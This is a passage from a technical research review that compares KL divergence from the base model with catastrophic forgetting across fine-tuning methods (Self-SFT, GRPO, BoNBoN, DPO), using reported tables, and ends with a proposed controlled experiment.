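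The Self-SFT result seems to contradict the digit test, where samples from the filtered policy πF caused the least forgetting, even though both methods have πF as their target. But a digit has ten possible labels, while the language model is trained on at most five of the many answers it could have given to a prompt. The model can lower its loss by learning the details of those few answers, which is one of the causes of excess divergence described in the previous section.

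### How far Self-SFT moved the models

*Retaining by Doing* reports KL(π0‖πθ) for its two smallest models. The researchers estimated it from 100 examples of the evaluation set but do not name the estimator or the unit, which is presumably the nat. Each cell gives the divergence, followed by the average loss on the other tasks in percentage points:

| Model and target task | Self-SFT | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO |
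|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 (6.9) | 61.1 (26.2) | 2.6 (1.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 (34.6) | 48.4 (28.9) | 4.1 (0.3) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 (25.3) | 1,254.7 (24.2) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 (3.0) | 47.8 (6.2) | 1.5 (0.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 (14.0) | 9.2 (11.9) | 0.4 (0.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 (19.5) | 846.6 (29.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

GRPO has by far the smallest divergence in every row. These runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, which probably lowered the figures somewhat. But the penalty is not the main reason for the low forgetting, because runs without it gave a similar trade-off, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

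The Self-SFT values are far too large to come from the filter. In this direction, a change in the pass rate contributes d(w‖a) to the divergence, in the notation of the previous section. If the fine-tuned model passes at least half the time, this contribution is at most ln[1/(1 − a)], which is 2.3 nats for a model that fails 10% of the time and 13.8 nats for one that fails once in a million answers. The four Self-SFT values for IFEval and Countdown range from 25 to 896 nats, so most of the movement must be drift.

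This is the clearest sign in these studies that training on a model's own accepted answers can change it far more than the filter requires. The realised divergence may have been smaller, because KL(π0‖πθ) can be very large when a model only stops giving some of the base policy's outputs.

### Disagreement about forgetting

The 18 pairs of values in the table have a correlation of 0.52, which the study describes as moderate. A straight line therefore accounts for 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues found using a quadratic curve. A quadratic curve always fits the same data at least as well as a line, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

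Pooling the three tasks explains much of the difference from the result of Shenfeld and colleagues. For the same model and method, divergences on Countdown are at least ten times those on the other tasks, while the losses are of similar size. When calculated separately for each target task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These correlations are much closer to their result, though each is based on only six models.

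The high correlations within tasks come largely from GRPO, which has both small divergences and small losses. Divergence poorly predicts which of the two supervised methods forgets more. In the table, the method with the larger divergence also had the larger loss in only two of six comparisons. Sampling error may have reversed some of these comparisons. If the log-ratios on Countdown had a standard deviation of 300 nats across examples, 100 examples would give a standard error of 30 nats, and the difference between 896 and 847 could easily be due to chance. Sampling error can't easily explain the results for the Llama and Qwen models on MMLU, unless the log-ratios vary a great deal there too.

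#### New facts from documents

Padmanabhan and colleagues found an even weaker relationship. They trained models on one of two sets of documents: KUP, which contains 5,000 invented news-style passages that contradict what the models know, and BioASQ, which contains 3,226 biomedical documents. They measured the mean KL per token on the training documents and correlated it with the losses on IFEval and on MATH. Each correlation covers six fine-tuned models:

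| Model | Documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative value means that models that moved further forgot less. With six models, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these is. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that their samples are small, but that is probably not the whole explanation. An R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. If that were the true correlation here, a sample of six models would have a correlation as low as −0.55 well under 1% of the time, assuming both quantities follow bell curves.

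#### Could measurement explain the difference?

The choice of text is the most likely cause. Training on a set of documents is meant to change how the model predicts them, so its divergence on those documents should be large. That divergence reflects both the intended learning and memorised wording, and neither necessarily affects how the model answers other prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on prompts from the new task, and *Retaining by Doing* used 100 examples from an evaluation set.

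Output length may matter too. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the predictor in the digit test as an average KL per token. Each output in that test is a single label, so the per-token average equals the KL of the whole output, and the result doesn't show which of the two predicts forgetting in long texts. The studies could also differ in the direction of the KL they measure.

The studies also define forgetting differently. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on a set of six benchmarks, while the correlations above use one benchmark at a time. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly damaged skills added by post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). For example, after training on KUP, the Qwen 7B model's score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 on MATH but only from 53.7 to 52.3 on BBH, a broad set of reasoning tasks. Across tasks, the correlation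 between the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. A single divergence per model can't predict losses that vary this much between benchmarks.

Fine-tuning on BioASQ also caused less forgetting. Five methods lowered the Qwen 7B model's IFEval score by 3 to 9 points, compared with 5 to 17 points on KUP. A narrower range usually weakens a correlation, because noise makes up more of the variation.

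These differences could explain the disagreement, but no study has varied them one at a time. Researchers with the saved models could do this without further training by computing both directions of the KL divergence, as sums and as means, on the same prompts. The contrary case of Rojas Nunez and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, differs in another way because they measured divergence on old tasks.

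#### Distance from the training answers

Khan and colleagues propose a second predictor of forgetting, the model's divergence from its training labels, and report that both this and the divergence from the base model are predictive. They estimate the new predictor by the loss on held-out reference solutions. In the MATH run described in the previous section, this loss fell during the first 1,000 steps, so the model was moving closer to the labels. By then, its accuracy on science questions had already fallen to 52.3%, two-thirds of the total drop. Growing distance from the labels can't explain this early drop in accuracy, but growing distance from the base model might, since training was changing the model's answers quickly during this period.

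### Models trained to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n needs n draws per answer, so developers have tried to train models that give similar answers in one draw. An upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy can be calculated from n. For n = 8, the bound is ln 8 − 7/8 = 1.20 nats, and the win rate against the base policy is 8/9, or 89%.

Gui and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on dialogues and on summaries of forum posts, with a reward model scoring the answers. They first tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best of 8 answers, which would reproduce the best-of-8 policy given unlimited data. The resulting model improved only marginally on the base policy and fell far short of the best-of-8 policy, unlike the models trained with Self-SFT.

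They then used the worst of the 8 answers too. Under the exact best-of-n policy, an answer at rank u has a log-ratio of ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so their log-ratios differ on average by

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8, the difference is 18.15 nats. Gui and colleagues trained the model to produce this difference for each pair of best and worst answers. This training controls only the difference, so the model can also reach it by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls by a larger factor. In their experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

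Gui and colleagues' final method, BoNBoN, combines this objective with supervised fine-tuning on the best answers, which stops the probability of those answers from falling. They plotted each model's win rate against its estimated KL(πθ‖π0). BoNBoN had the best trade-off between the two of the trained models and came closest to best-of-n itself. In the dialogue task with n = 8, its win rate was around 85%, compared with 89% for actual best-of-8.

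The win rate also helps check the divergence estimate. Gui and colleagues show that the policy with the highest win rate for its divergence multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where u is the answer's rank and a larger c favours high ranks more strongly. Its win rate is e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c. A win rate of 85% requires c to be about 6.6, which gives a divergence of 0.90 nats. No model can win 85% of the time with less, so an estimate clearly below 0.90 nats would indicate a measurement error. A well-trained imitation of best-of-8 with this win rate should have a divergence between 0.90 and about 1.20 nats, and any excess is likely to be drift.

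Two other methods for learning from preferences, DPO and IPO, reached comparable win rates but nearly doubled the average length of the answers. Gui and colleagues found that the estimated KL did not reflect this change, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating KL. But the true divergence may itself have been small. If a model's probability of stopping falls from 0.02 to 0.01 at every token and nothing else changes, its average output grows from 50 to 100 tokens, but the divergence is only 0.31 nats. Readers notice such a change at once, so developers should report output length along with KL.

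#### Why one method fell short and the other overshot

Self-SFT and supervised fine-tuning on the best of 8 both train a model on its own selected answers, but Self-SFT moved the models too far, while fine-tuning on the best of 8 hardly improved them. The difference in learning rates may explain this. Gui and colleagues used 0.0000005, while *Retaining by Doing* used 0.0001 for its two small models, 200 times as high. The studies also used different models, tasks and optimisers, so this comparison alone proves little.

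A test in *Retaining by Doing* supports the explanation. With the learning rate for Self-SFT cut to a tenth, the model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten passes over the data instead of two. The filter and its nominal divergence were the same in both cases, so a developer can't predict from the filter alone whether the realised divergence will be below or above the nominal one.

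### An experiment that would compare the two figures

None of these studies reports both the acceptance rate of a pass/fail filter and the actual divergence of a model trained on the accepted samples. Self-SFT comes closest, since the researchers drew five answers per prompt and must have known how many were correct. To compare the two, they would also have needed to estimate KL(πθ‖π0) from fresh outputs of the trained model.

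A suitable experiment could use a grader with an adjustable threshold, so that the same base policy passes about 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 or 1/64 of its answers. It would have the following steps:

1. Choose 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 similar held-out prompts. For each training prompt, draw answers until four pass, and estimate the nominal cost from the number of draws with the harmonic formula. Do the same for the held-out prompts, without using their answers for training. The strictest filter takes about 256 draws per prompt if all prompts are equally hard.
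2. Build a control dataset with four answers per prompt chosen at random, whatever the grader's verdict. Its nominal cost is zero.
3. Fine-tune the base policy on each dataset with several learning rates and random seeds, and save checkpoints along the way.
4. Draw four fresh outputs per held-out prompt from each checkpoint at temperature 1, without truncation. Grade them, sum k1 over each output, and split the divergence into the change in pass rate and the drift.
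5. Repeat the measurement on the training prompts to detect memorised answers, and test the checkpoints on older benchmarks.

With the larger spreads assumed in the section on error bars, each divergence would have a standard error of about 0.11 nats, small compared with the 1.39-nat difference between neighbouring filters at the strict end.

The control is the most informative part because random selection leaves the target distribution unchanged, so any divergence comes from the finite dataset and the training itself. If the control diverges by 0.1 nats and the filtered models approach ln(1/w) as their pass rates approach 100%, the filter determines how far a model moves. If the control diverges by 5 nats, the training settings matter much more than the strictness of the filter.

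Two more groups of models would connect the experiment to research on forgetting. The first would train on accepted answers from a different model, with the same number per prompt, to show how much of the divergence comes from using another model's text. The second would train on new answers sampled and filtered before every pass, as in Iterative-SFT. If the second group forgot less than models trained on a single set of the base policy's answers, but had the same realised divergence, then KL(πθ‖π0) could not explain the benefit of fresh samples.
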